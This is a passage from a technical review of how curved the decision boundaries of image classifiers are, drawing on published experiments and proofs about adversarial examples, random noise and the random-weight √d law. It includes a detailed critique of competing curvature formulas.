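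The single constant 0.72 can't be exact for every p, even when the decision boundary is a plane. With ε = 1.5% and a random weight vector, the normal approximation gives ζ₀ = 0.65 at p = 2 and 1.13 at p = ∞, so 0.72 overestimates the tolerated ℓ2 noise by about 10% and underestimates the tolerated ℓ∞ noise by about 36%.

Later indirect support comes from *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which tested networks on six kinds of nearly invisible ℓp noise. The error of a standard DenseNet, a convolutional network, rose from 5.4% to about 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.2% to about 26.1% on CIFAR-100, relative increases of 17% and 12%. Each kind of noise has a standard deviation of roughly 0.01 per value on a 0–1 scale, so a flat boundary would have to lie within about 0.02 of an image for the noise to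 matter much. Only a small share of images should be that close, which fits the small increase in error.

Siedel and colleagues also found that training on one kind of ℓp noise made networks more robust to the others, as expected if robustness depends mainly on the noise's standard deviation. The exception was noise that sets a small fraction of the values to 0 or 1. Training on it gave much less protection against the other kinds, and training on the others gave little protection against it. Such large changes to individual values may push a network outside the range where it is close to linear.

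### Predicting how coarsely an image can be rounded

Rounding pixel values to multiples of a step Δ changes each value by at most Δ/2. If the errors behave like independent uniform noise, the estimate for p = ∞ gives the largest step that leaves the label unchanged with probability 1 − ε:

Δ = (2ζ₀/√π)·√d·‖r_∞*‖_∞.

An image then needs about 255/Δ levels per value, or log₂(255/Δ) bits. Halving the adversarial distance adds one bit. For a colour photograph, Δ is about 315 times the ℓ∞ adversarial distance. If r* = 50 and the normal is typical, that distance is about 0.16 grey levels, so the step can be about 51 grey levels. The image then needs only five levels, or 2.3 bits per value, compared with 8 bits in the original.

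Franceschi and colleagues tested the prediction on 8,000 ImageNet validation images by finding how many bits VGG-19 needed to keep its label. They report good agreement and found that most images could be reduced to about 3 bits. For example, VGG-19 mislabelled a photograph of a pug at 1 and 2 bits but labelled it correctly at 3. The underestimate of tolerated ℓ∞ noise would make the prediction too high by only about 0.65 bits out of 8.

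Franceschi and colleagues used dithering, which scatters rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, to make the images look better. It also brings the errors closer to the assumption of independent noise. Without dithering, large areas of a smooth sky would round the same way, shifting their brightness uniformly.

### Noise on white pixels only

The last experiment tested the covariance result with image-dependent noise. Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with a variance proportional to their brightness, and scaled it to the same total strength for every image. If the boundary normal is typical, the total strength needed should not depend on how many pixels are white. With ε = 15%, they predicted a noise scale between ½√d and 2√d times r*, or 194 to 776 times r* for a colour photograph.

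Most results for VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet validation images fell roughly within this range, but for images with many white pixels the ratio could exceed the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the normal is not random with respect to them. By the exact formula, a ratio of 2√d means the normal's squared weight on the white pixels is only about a quarter of its average over the image.

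The limited range of pixel values complicates this explanation. With r* = 50, noise of length √d·r* on a tenth of the pixel values has a standard deviation of about 160 grey levels in each. Clipping to the maximum value of 255 would remove about half of the noise at a fully white pixel. That would also raise the ratio, even if the normal had no special relation to the background.

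## How curved the boundaries of trained networks are

The √d law and its versions for sparse, rounding and correlated noise all require a boundary that stays close to its tangent plane. The semi-random distances of the LeNet and VGG networks are consistent with such a boundary, but curvatures of opposite sign could cancel and give the same result. Measuring the curvature directly requires the second derivatives of the network's scores.

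### From second derivatives to curvature

Let z be the boundary point nearest an image of class i, where class j ties with it, and let F = f_j − f_i. F is negative on the image's side of the boundary and positive on the other side, so its gradient ∇F(z) points straight away from the image. Take a step of length s from z along a unit vector v in the tangent plane. The gradient has no component along v, so to second order F changes by ½s²·vᵀHv, where the Hessian H is the d by d matrix of all second derivatives of F at z. If the change is positive, the step has ended on the rival's side, and getting back to the boundary takes a move of ½s²·vᵀHv/‖∇F(z)‖ towards the image. Along v the boundary is therefore close to a parabola with curvature

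κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F(z)‖.

A positive value means the boundary curves around the image. Doubling all the scores doesn't move the boundary, and it doesn't change κ(v) either, because H and the gradient both double.

The largest value of κ(v) over all tangent directions is the first principal curvature. The next is the largest value among the directions perpendicular to that one, and so on for all d − 1. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, define them this way. Equivalently, they are eigenvalues of the matrix

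PHP / ‖∇F(z)‖, with P = I − nnᵀ and n = ∇F(z)/‖∇F(z)‖,

where P removes the component of a vector along the normal n. This matrix has d eigenvalues. The one that belongs to n itself is always zero and is not a curvature.

Papers differ in their sign conventions and in how they use "principal curvature". Computing F as f_i − f_j reverses the sign of every curvature. This report uses the same sign convention as *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), in which a positively curved boundary is easier to reach than a flat one along a sideways direction. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses "principal curvature" more loosely, for the average curvature along one fixed direction at the boundary points of many images.

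The most common kind of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero inside each piece and doesn't exist at the creases between them. Taken literally, the formula gives zero curvature almost everywhere, even for a boundary that bends a great deal, because all the bending is in the creases.

Finite differences are one way around this. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues compute the gradient at two points a distance h apart and divide the change by h, which approximates the product of the Hessian with the direction of the step. The result is an average over the step and depends on h, because a longer step crosses more creases. They regard this as an advantage because they care about a neighbourhood of the image rather than a single point.

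The other way is to train a network without creases. Paiton and colleagues used exponential linear units (ELUs), whose output equals the input when the input is positive and levels off smoothly when it is negative. The second derivative of an ELU jumps at zero but stays finite, so the formula applies. They report that switching to ELUs hardly affected accuracy, but they measured the curvature of an ELU network, not of the ReLU networks in common use.

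The size of the Hessian is a further obstacle to measuring curvature. It has 3,072² = 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 network and 22.7 billion for a network that takes 224 by 224 colour photographs. Published work therefore lists all the principal curvatures only for small images.

### Sections of the boundary

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of three classifiers but did not compute their curvature. For each classifier, they chose a test image at random and plotted the classes in the plane containing the adversarial perturbation and one random direction, with both axes in units of r*. The boundaries were almost straight, except at junctions where the boundaries with two different classes meet. These junctions do not contradict Theorem 2 and its corollary, which concern pairwise boundaries.

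They then estimated the curvature of the curves in one of the plots and found that it satisfied the corollary's condition for a subspace of m = 10⁻³d dimensions. They take this as a sign that the curvature assumption holds in practice, but concede that the curvature of a plane curve is not the inscribed-ball curvature κ that the theorem depends on.

The claim is weaker than it sounds. For a colour photograph, m = 10⁻³d is 151 dimensions, and with δ = 0.05 the condition requires a radius of curvature of at least about 6,900 r*. A median random line runs 575 r* before it meets a flat boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with a radius of 6,900 r* departs from its tangent plane by 24 r*, so the √d law, which assumes a flat boundary, would fail completely for ordinary random noise, even though the boundary can look straight in a plot.

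### Profiles of principal curvatures

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured boundary curvature in two CIFAR-10 networks: a LeNet and a Network in Network (NiN), a convolutional design with small fully connected networks inside its layers. For each of 1,000 random validation images, they computed all the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point and sorted them. They then averaged the sorted lists over the images.

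The great majority of the 3,071 curvatures were close to zero for both networks. Of the few that were clearly nonzero, most were negative, so on balance the boundary near a natural image curves away from it. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), also reports the same asymmetry for other images, other networks and ImageNet. The strongly curved directions are largely the same across images.

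A separate experiment in the paper is consistent with the negative bias. On ImageNet networks, random mixtures of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. A convex region would contain every mixture of the images inside it, so the class regions are not convex, and their boundaries must curve away from the images in at least some places.

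The text of the 2017 paper gives the average curvature near natural images as negative, but its table lists a positive average for 97% of LeNet's boundary points and 94% of NiN's. The order of subtraction probably explains the mismatch. With the image's own class first, F = f_i − f_j, the formula gives positive values for a boundary that curves away from the image.

Fawzi and colleagues' method for detecting adversarial examples supports this reading. An adversarial image lies just past the boundary, so a stretch of boundary that curves away from the original image curves around the altered one. The detector subtracts the score of the image's current label from each rival's score, the same order used here. It then averages the curvature over random directions and all rivals, and flags the image if the average is positive. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the detector was right more than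 95% of the time at the best threshold. The class with the largest positive curvature was the original label for 92% of the altered images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. Detection got worse when they multiplied the perturbations by two or five, as expected for a method that relies on the shape of the nearby boundary. The evidence is slightly weaker because the detector evaluates the derivatives at the image instead of at the boundary point, assuming the two are close enough.

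### Curvature around adversarial directions

Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They used a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each trained on CIFAR-10 once in the ordinary way and once on adversarial examples with perturbations of length up to 0.5. They tested the networks on 100 images, ten per class, that all the networks labelled correctly.

For each image, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 in total. They required every perturbed image to keep its values between 0 and 1. The first m perturbations span an adversarial subspace, whereas the 2016 theorem concerns random subspaces. Inside each adversarial subspace, they drew 100 random directions and located the boundary along each by bisection.

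The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the boundary in the tenth direction was still within 0.25 for about 89% of the images. For at least 43% of the images, the nearby boundary can't be a single plane. If a plane lies at distance r* and perpendicular directions meet it at distances t₁, t₂ and so on, the sum of the values (r*/t_k)² is at most 1. Ten distances of 0.25 or less then require r* to be at most 0.079, but only 46% of the images have an r* of 0.1 or less. Nine flat boundaries, one for each rival class, could explain ten such directions in most cases, but not 50 at nearly the same distance.

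Paiton and colleagues also checked their sampling on one image. In its 50-dimensional adversarial subspace, the mean distance to the boundary over 100 random directions was 0.0933, and over ten repeats this mean had a standard deviation of only 0.0007. Single distances therefore varied by no more than about 8%. If the boundary were a single flat surface, half of the directions would never meet it, and the others would meet it at very different distances. Instead, the boundary encloses the image almost evenly within these 50 dimensions. The true spread could be larger, because they counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range, and for the ordinary network as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a point.

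They conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions near an image and are not isolated pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

For the curvature itself they took 50 of the images and ten adversarial directions for each, using ELU versions of the ResNet-50. They found that:

- boundary points between an image and its adversarial copy had a larger mean curvature than points between two ordinary test images;
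- curvatures within adversarial subspaces were much larger than within random subspaces;
- for the ordinary network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, both in the full space and within the adversarial subspaces.

A smaller run with the WideResNet, on ten images and eight directions each, gave similar profiles.

The boundary can have negative curvature and still enclose the image if the rival regions reach towards the image in several separate bulges. It would curve away from the image at the tip of each bulge, where the search finds its nearest point, and fold back around the image in the gaps between bulges. Some of the two-dimensional sections that Paiton and colleagues plotted show the boundary lying much farther out between two adversarial directions than along either of them. They did not measure curvature in the gaps, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

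### Flatter boundaries after adversarial training

Adversarial training flattened the boundary of the ResNet-50, and more so near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images. The difference was large within adversarial subspaces and smaller within random ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They trained these networks on adversarial examples for a further 20 and 10 epochs (passes through the data), respectively. Afterwards, the boundary was farther from the image and straighter in cross-sections containing the normal to the boundary and a random direction.

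They measured this effect in the curvature of the training loss, which can differ from the curvature of the boundary. A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, but its usual training loss is curved, only along the normal to the boundary. In their networks, the average cosine between the gradient of the loss and the direction in which the loss curves most was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with 1 for a linear classifier. Much of the loss curvature that remains after adversarial training therefore lies along the gradient, where it doesn't bend the boundary.

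A flatter boundary does not guarantee that the √d law holds more accurately, because the correction depends on curvature multiplied by r*. Using the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues list, one can estimate that half of the images change label at a perturbation length of about 0.11 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 0.84 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's curvature would therefore have to be about one-eighth as large to keep the product constant. Paiton and colleagues report the distances and curvatures separately and do not compare the products.

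### Are the older formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues claim that earlier work computed boundary curvature incorrectly and that only their formula is right. If so, the LeNet and NiN profiles would be useless.

They argue that projecting the Hessian of F onto the tangent plane can't give the boundary's curvature, because the Hessian describes the graph of F, a surface in d + 1 dimensions whose normal differs from the boundary's. To support this, they tested three formulas on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one over the radius, and computed the mean error of each in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions at radii of 0.1, 1 and 10. Their own formula was exact up to rounding, while the formula of Poole and colleagues and the one in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis were not.

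The following check of these numbers, from neither side of the dispute, compares selected published errors with the errors two simple causes would produce.

| Dimensions n | Radius R | Error, Poole and colleagues | 1/(nR) | Error, Moosavi Dezfooli | Error from an unnormalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31,000 | 31,920 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 72 |
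| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 152 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 150,000 | 159,920 |

In all nine cases, the error of Poole and colleagues' formula is exactly 1/(nR), the error that results from averaging n − 1 correct curvatures of 1/R and one zero over n values. The zero is the eigenvalue for the normal direction, and excluding it makes the formula exact. Fawzi and colleagues already excluded it in 2017 by defining the principal curvatures as the nonzero eigenvalues of the projected Hessian.

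The thesis prints an incorrect projection, P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which doesn't divide the gradient by its length. The 2017 paper and its published version print the same formula. This P correctly leaves tangent vectors unchanged, but it multiplies the normal by 1 − ‖∇F‖² instead of removing it. On a sphere, the result is n − 1 correct curvatures and one spurious value of (1 − ‖∇F‖²)²/R. The last column of the table gives the error this causes if ‖∇F‖ = 2√n·R. It matches all nine published errors if those were cut off after two digits instead of rounded. The test function as printed, xᵀx, has a gradient of length only 2R, so the function in the code was presumably √n times larger.

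As for the theoretical objection, the general formula that Paiton and colleagues derive in their appendix (equation 7) is the projected-Hessian formula, with a minus sign because of their order of subtraction. It applies the Hessian of F to two tangent vectors and divides by the length of the gradient. Their working version, which writes the boundary as a graph over d − 1 of the coordinates, contains an error. In the second derivative of that graph (equation 13), one mixed derivative has the index j where the chain rule gives i. The sphere test can't reveal this error because the mixed derivatives of xᵀx are all zero. The faulty term also vanishes if the axes are first rotated so that the gradient lies along the last one. Paiton and colleagues recommend a change of axes for numerical stability, so their results may well be unaffected.

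If the code followed the printed formula, without the normalisation, the matrix behind the older profiles would still be correct on the tangent plane and wrong only in the row and column of the normal. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, each true principal curvature would then lie between two neighbouring values of the published list, so the largest and smallest true curvatures couldn't fall outside the published range. Because nearly all of the 3,072 published values are close to zero, the boundary would also have to be nearly flat in most directions. The missing normalisation therefore wouldn't change the overall shape of the profile, including its lean towards negative values.

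The mean curvature is less reliable because one spurious value could outweigh thousands of small curvatures that nearly cancel, and could even reverse the sign of the average. Paiton and colleagues' formula contains no such spurious term, so their finding of a negative mean on a different network is useful confirmation. They also acknowledge that the earlier papers may have computed the right values in their own settings.

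### Random noise depends on the sum of the curvatures

Theorem 2 limits the boundary's curvature at its most curved point, in the most curved direction. Robustness to random noise depends on a much milder condition, so the theorem's prediction can hold even when its condition fails badly.

Let κ₁, κ₂ and so on be the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest the image, and let K be their sum. Along a random line whose unit vector has components a₁, a₂ and so on in the principal directions, the boundary's curvature is

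κ₁a₁² + κ₂a₂² + ….

Each a_k² averages 1/d, so this curvature averages K/d, which is practically the mean curvature. Fawzi and colleagues used this fact to estimate the mean curvature from a sample of random directions. With K/d in place of κ in the parabola formula, the number of dimensions cancels. The distance in a random subspace of m dimensions changes by a relative amount of about

−r*K / (2m),

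and the median distance along a single random line by about −1.1·r*K.

So the √d law holds only if r* times the sum of the principal curvatures is small compared with 1, though the largest curvature need not be tiny. The table shows how curvature affects the median random-noise distance for a colour photograph, computed from the parabola model for several sets of principal curvatures.

| Principal curvatures times r* | Sum | Change in median distance |
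|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in one direction, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | −9% |
| 6.6·10⁻⁷ in every direction | 0.1 | −9% |
| −0.1 in one direction, 0 in the rest | −0.1 | +13% |
| −6.6·10⁻⁷ in every direction | −0.1 | +14% |
| 0.1 in one direction, −0.1 in another, 0 in the rest | 0 | −1% |

It hardly matters whether the same total curvature lies in one direction or is spread over 150,527, but the two cases differ greatly under Theorem 2. With δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the inscribed-ball curvature to 1.2·10⁻⁹ divided by r* for a single random line. The boundary in the first row exceeds this limit by a factor of about 80 million, and the one in the second row by a factor of about 550.

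The theorem needs such a strict condition because it uses only the radius of a ball that fits against the boundary. A ball curves equally in every direction and with the same sign, so the proof must allow for a worst case in which the curvatures sum to (d − 1)·κ. In trained networks, most of the boundary's curvatures are close to zero and the rest are a mix of positive and negative, so their sum is a small fraction of (d − 1) times the largest.

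For a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, the measured distance in 31-dimensional subspaces is only 7 or 8% longer than it would be with a flat boundary. If curvature explains this excess, the boundary's mean curvature times r* is about −0.0015. In magnitude, that already exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.0008 for such subspaces, and the largest curvature must be greater still.

Even when the curvatures sum to nearly zero, distances along individual random lines can differ a lot from the flat values, because a single line doesn't sample all directions equally. The curvature along a random line scatters around the mean with a standard deviation of about √(2(κ₁² + κ₂² + …))/d. Suppose 1,000 directions have a curvature of 0.01/r* and another 1,000 have −0.01/r*. The sum is zero, but by the time a line has covered the median distance, the boundary has typically moved by 0.7 r* in one direction or the other.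 In a random subspace, this scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/m, like the effect of the sum, so it no longer matters when m is in the hundreds.

The same reasoning explains why Paiton and colleagues found so little curvature in random subspaces and why the 2016 sections, drawn through random directions, are nearly straight. Curvature along a random direction is the mean of thousands of mostly tiny values, plus a small scatter, so it stays small even when the boundary bends strongly in a few adversarial directions. The 2016 sections are therefore poor evidence about κ, but they do show the curvature that random noise encounters.

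The effect of their adversarial subspaces on random-noise robustness depends on how the boundary curves in the remaining directions. Suppose the boundary curved around an image with a radius close to r* in 49 directions, as the one image evenly enclosed in 50 dimensions suggests, and were flat in all the others. Then r*K would be about 49, and the median random-noise distance on CIFAR-10 would fall from 82 r* to roughly 10 r*. But the ordinary network's mean curvature over the full space tended to be negative, so the other 3,000 or so directions must more than offset any such enclosure, and random noise should have to travel farther than the √d law predicts.

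How much farther a random line must travel to reach the boundary depends on whether the curvature at the nearest point persists. For the LeNet, r*K would be about −4.6, and if the boundary kept bending at that rate, only about one random line in 400 would reach it. Neither second derivatives nor finite differences over a short step can show whether the curvature persists, because a random line travels tens or hundreds of times r* before it reaches the boundary. Testing this would require computing the change in the gradient over steps of that length.

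## What is proved about curvature in networks with random weights

The 2016 theorem on random subspaces assumes that the boundary has low curvature. For networks with random weights, like those a network has before training, researchers can calculate the curvature instead of assuming a limit on it.

### Why random weights make a proof possible

In the standard set-up, each weight is an independent normal random variable with mean zero and variance equal to one over the number of inputs to its layer. The image x is a fixed vector of d pixels with length √d, so a typical pixel value has size 1. Each neuron in the first layer then receives a signal of size about 1, and signals stay roughly that size in later layers. The network has one output f(x), whose sign is the label, so the decision boundary is the set of points where f is zero.

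Rotating the space of images doesn't change the distribution of the weights, so no direction is special. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show that the gradient of a random ReLU network at x therefore points in a uniformly random direction. Their networks have no biases (constants added to the neurons' inputs), so f(x) is exactly the product of the gradient with x. If the network were linear near x, its distance to the boundary would be

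|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖·|cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between x and a random direction. This is typically about ‖x‖/√d, which is 1 in these units. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph it is 0.26% of the image's length. What remains is to prove that the gradient hardly changes along the way.

### One gradient step to the boundary

The clearest proof is for networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

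f(x) = (1/√k)·(a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)),

where k is the number of hidden neurons, ψ is the activation function, the w's are random weight vectors of length about 1, and each a is +1 or −1 at random. For a smooth ψ the argument has three parts.

1. The output is a sum of k terms of size 1 with random signs, divided by √k, so its size is about 1.
2. The gradient has a length of about 1, by a similar calculation.
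3. Along a fixed direction u, the second derivative is a sum of the terms a·(w·u)²·ψ″(w·x), divided by √k. Each (w·u)² is about 1/d, so the total is about 1/d. To cover the worst direction, one has to check a grid of directions whose number grows exponentially with d. The largest of that many nearly normal values is about √d times the typical one, so the second derivative is at most about 1/√d in any direction, up to logarithmic factors.

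If the hidden layer is wide, moving the input a distance of 1 therefore changes the gradient by only about 1/√d of its length. The output falls almost as fast as a linear function would, and a single step of constant length along the gradient changes the output's sign.

A ReLU has no useful second derivative, so Bubeck and colleagues instead count the neurons that switch on or off. A step of length 1 turns the image vector by an angle of about 1/√d. For a colour photograph, such a step in a fixed direction would switch about 0.08% of the neurons. But the attacker picks the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to bound the effect for all directions at once.

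The idea began with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), which requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. With this narrowing, a weight matrix can still move its output in every direction after the ReLU sets many of its inputs to zero, so the gradient stays large everywhere near x. Following the gradient downhill must then reach the boundary. The proof bounds the distance to an adversarial example but not the curvature of the boundary, because a large gradient can still change direction.

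Bartlett and colleagues extended near-linearity to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. They write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer and show that every term is small. The size of each term depends on the narrowest layer up to that point, because the image of a ball around x can't have more dimensions than that layer has neurons.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. The network's behaviour at x depends on the first weight matrix only through its product with x, so one can redraw the rest of the matrix independently. They use this to calculate the joint distribution of the outputs at x and at the end of the gradient step, which shows that the network is almost linear along the gradient. Their result therefore gives little information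 about the boundary's curvature, which depends on how the boundary bends in directions perpendicular to the gradient.

Convolutional networks are harder to analyze because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) split the images into waves of different frequencies, which a convolution treats separately, and bound how much each layer stretches each wave. They use these bounds to prove that one step changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. Their sketch of a simplified proof only requires that the gradient change by no more than a third of its guaranteed minimum length, which is a much weaker form of linearity.

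The table lists the conditions, with step lengths for an image of length √d.

| Result | Activation | Hidden layers | Width | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | any fixed number | each layer much narrower than the last | constant, up to logarithms |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | one | less than exponential in d | constant |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | one | from about d·ln²d to exp(d^0.24) | constant |
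| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | any fixed number | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | constant, but exponential in depth |
| Montanari and Wu | almost any | any fixed number | any widths that grow with d | grows as slowly as one likes |
| Daniely and Mehalel | smooth, convolutional | any fixed number | few more channels than in the last layer | constant |

These results concern very large d, and the constants can be enormous. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (C·ℓ·ln d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and d_max = 150,528, the required width is about 10²⁵⁸ neurons.

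In experiments, random networks behave as predicted at far smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested random ReLU networks by looking for the shortest gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they found such a step for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result, though the sizes needed seemed to grow with depth.

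### From the adversarial step to random noise

These steps are all about 1 unit long, whereas random noise must be about √d units long to reach a flat boundary. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the networks are nearly linear over any distance much shorter than √d, which falls just short of the length random noise needs.

The proven range includes semi-random perturbations. If the boundary were flat, the distance to it in a random m-dimensional subspace would be about √(d/m) units. Over that distance, the worst-case second derivative of 1/√d shifts the boundary by at most about √d/(2m) units, compared with an adversarial distance of about 1. For a wide smooth network with one hidden layer, the √(d/m) rule therefore holds whenever m is well above √d, which is 388 for a colour photograph. With the typical second derivative of 1/d, the shift is only about 1/(2m), and a few dozen dimensions would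 be enough.

The effect of curvature along a single random line depends on the sum of the principal curvatures. Each neuron contributes about a·ψ″(w·x)/√k to this sum, since its weight vector has length 1. The signs are random, so the sum is of order 1 for any d. Curvature therefore changes the median random-noise distance by a constant fraction, even in high dimensions. This estimate is not in the 2021 paper but follows from its formula for the second derivatives.

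For wide ReLU networks one can calculate the effect of noise exactly. Suppose we add Gaussian noise as long as the image itself. The noisy image makes an angle of 45° with the original, and a random linear classifier separates two vectors at that angle with probability 45/180, or 25%. In a ReLU network each layer turns an angle θ between two signals into a new angle θ′, where

cos θ′ = sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

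Bartlett and colleagues use this formula to study very deep networks. The chance that the label changes is the last angle divided by 180°. The gradient's direction is random at any depth, so the flat-boundary prediction stays at 25%.

| Hidden layers | Labels changed by noise as long as the image |
|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 25% |
| 1 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 19.3% |
| 6 | 15.9% |
| 10 | 12.9% |

With one hidden layer, assuming a flat boundary overestimates how often noise changes the label by only about a tenth, although the noise switches a quarter of the neurons on or off. The error grows with depth. The overestimate is consistent with a boundary that tends to curve away from the image. Trained networks show the same tendency, so part of it may be present before training.

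A random ReLU network can be deep enough to have no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90%, a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of suitable width gives almost the same output for all images of equal length, so nearly every image gets the same label. Montanari and Wu point out that this example depends on the labels being so unbalanced. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each label covers a substantial share of them, most inputs must lie close to the boundary, however deep the network is.

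### Exponential curvature in the chaotic regime

Poole and colleagues, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also used random weights, but with the activation function tanh, random biases and a variance of σ_w² over the number of inputs. They calculated how two nearby inputs move relative to each other as they pass through the layers. The squared distance between them is multiplied at each layer by

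χ₁ = σ_w² · (average of φ′(√q·z)² over a standard normal z),

where φ is the activation function and q is the mean squared signal, which settles down within about four layers. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs converge. If it is above 1, they separate, and Poole and colleagues call the network chaotic.

To measure the boundary, they moved random points onto it and computed the second derivatives there. Their default setting was well inside the chaotic regime, with σ_w = 4, biases of standard deviation 0.3 and 1,000 neurons per layer. They plotted the four largest and four smallest principal curvatures, and all eight grew exponentially in size with depth. This finding is numerical, and their proofs concern curves passing through the network, not the boundary.

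The larger weights alone don't explain the difference. A tanh network with σ_w = 4 and no biases is equivalent to one with the standard variance and the activation tanh(4x). Montanari and Wu's theorem covers this activation, so at any fixed depth, if d and the widths are large enough, one short gradient step still reaches the boundary of a chaotic network.

A better explanation is that the adversarial distance shrinks as the curvature grows. With σ_w = 4 and biases of 0.3, the formula gives χ₁ ≈ 2.4, so each layer multiplies the length of the gradient by about 1.5 while the output keeps its size. After ten layers the gradient is about 75 times as long, and the adversarial distance is about 75 times shorter. The same theory, applied to second derivatives in very wide networks, gives a typical curvature that grows at the same rate. The product of the two, which determines how well the √(d/m)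 rule works, levels off at about 5/d. (This is a rough estimate made for this comparison, not a result from the paper.)

By that estimate, curvature would change the distance in a random subspace of a few hundred dimensions by about 1%, even in a deep chaotic network. Along a single random line, the correction would be larger than the distance to a flat boundary, so the √d law would fail. Curvature can therefore have little effect on adversarial robustness and a large effect on robustness to random noise, and exponential growth in curvature is compatible with both.

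The eight plotted curvatures are also the most extreme of 999 and include both signs, so they don't determine the sum of all 999. In the network with one hidden layer, the largest second derivative can be about √d times the typical one.

The results differ for deep networks. The proofs fix the number of layers and let the widths grow, while Poole and colleagues fixed the width at 1,000 and added layers. The constants in the proofs get exponentially worse with depth, so the proofs guarantee nothing for networks of that shape. Montanari and Wu expect the function to become rougher in deep random networks, so that adversarial examples still exist but a single gradient step is less likely to find them.

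### From random weights to trained ones

Training changes the weights to fit the data, so none of these theorems automatically applies to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linearity they started with. Montanari and Wu mention one result about trained networks. ReLU networks with one hidden layer that classify their training set perfectly are provably fragile if the number of training examples is at most about √d. For a colour photograph that is about 388 examples, far fewer than people normally use to train an image classifier.

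Daniely and Schacham trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. The image vectors had Euclidean length 28, so the theory for random weights predicts adversarial distances of about 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The hidden layers all had the same width, so the networks didn't satisfy the theorem's condition on layer widths even before training.

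DeepFool's average perturbation on CIFAR-10 is 2.3% of the image's length, close to the 1/√d = 1.8% expected for random weights. On MNIST it is 20%, far above the expected 3.6%, so training can evidently push the boundary several times farther away than random weights would, at least on an easy task. Even a matching distance wouldn't show that the curvature matches, because the theorems of Daniely and Schacham and of Montanari and Wu give the same distance without bounding the sideways curvature.

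Random weights are also a poor model for which directions are curved. With the weight distributions above, every direction in image space is equally likely to be strongly curved, so the curved directions are unrelated to the content of natural images. In trained networks, the strongly curved directions are largely the same from one image to the next.

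## The few curved directions and noise confined to them

The √(d/m) rule applies only to directions drawn at random, so it does not guarantee robustness in the strongly curved directions that different images share. Noise confined to these directions changes labels at much shorter lengths than ordinary noise does, and a single perturbation built from them can change the labels of most images.

### Noise inside and outside the shared directions

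Fawzi and colleagues found these directions in 2017 for a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They took 100 random training images, computed the most curved principal directions at the boundary point nearest each one, and combined them into a matrix. Its leading singular vectors are the curved directions the images have most in common. At the boundary points of 1,000 validation images, the boundary curved far more along the first of these vectors than along random directions. Each vector looks like a small striped patch confined to one part of the image.

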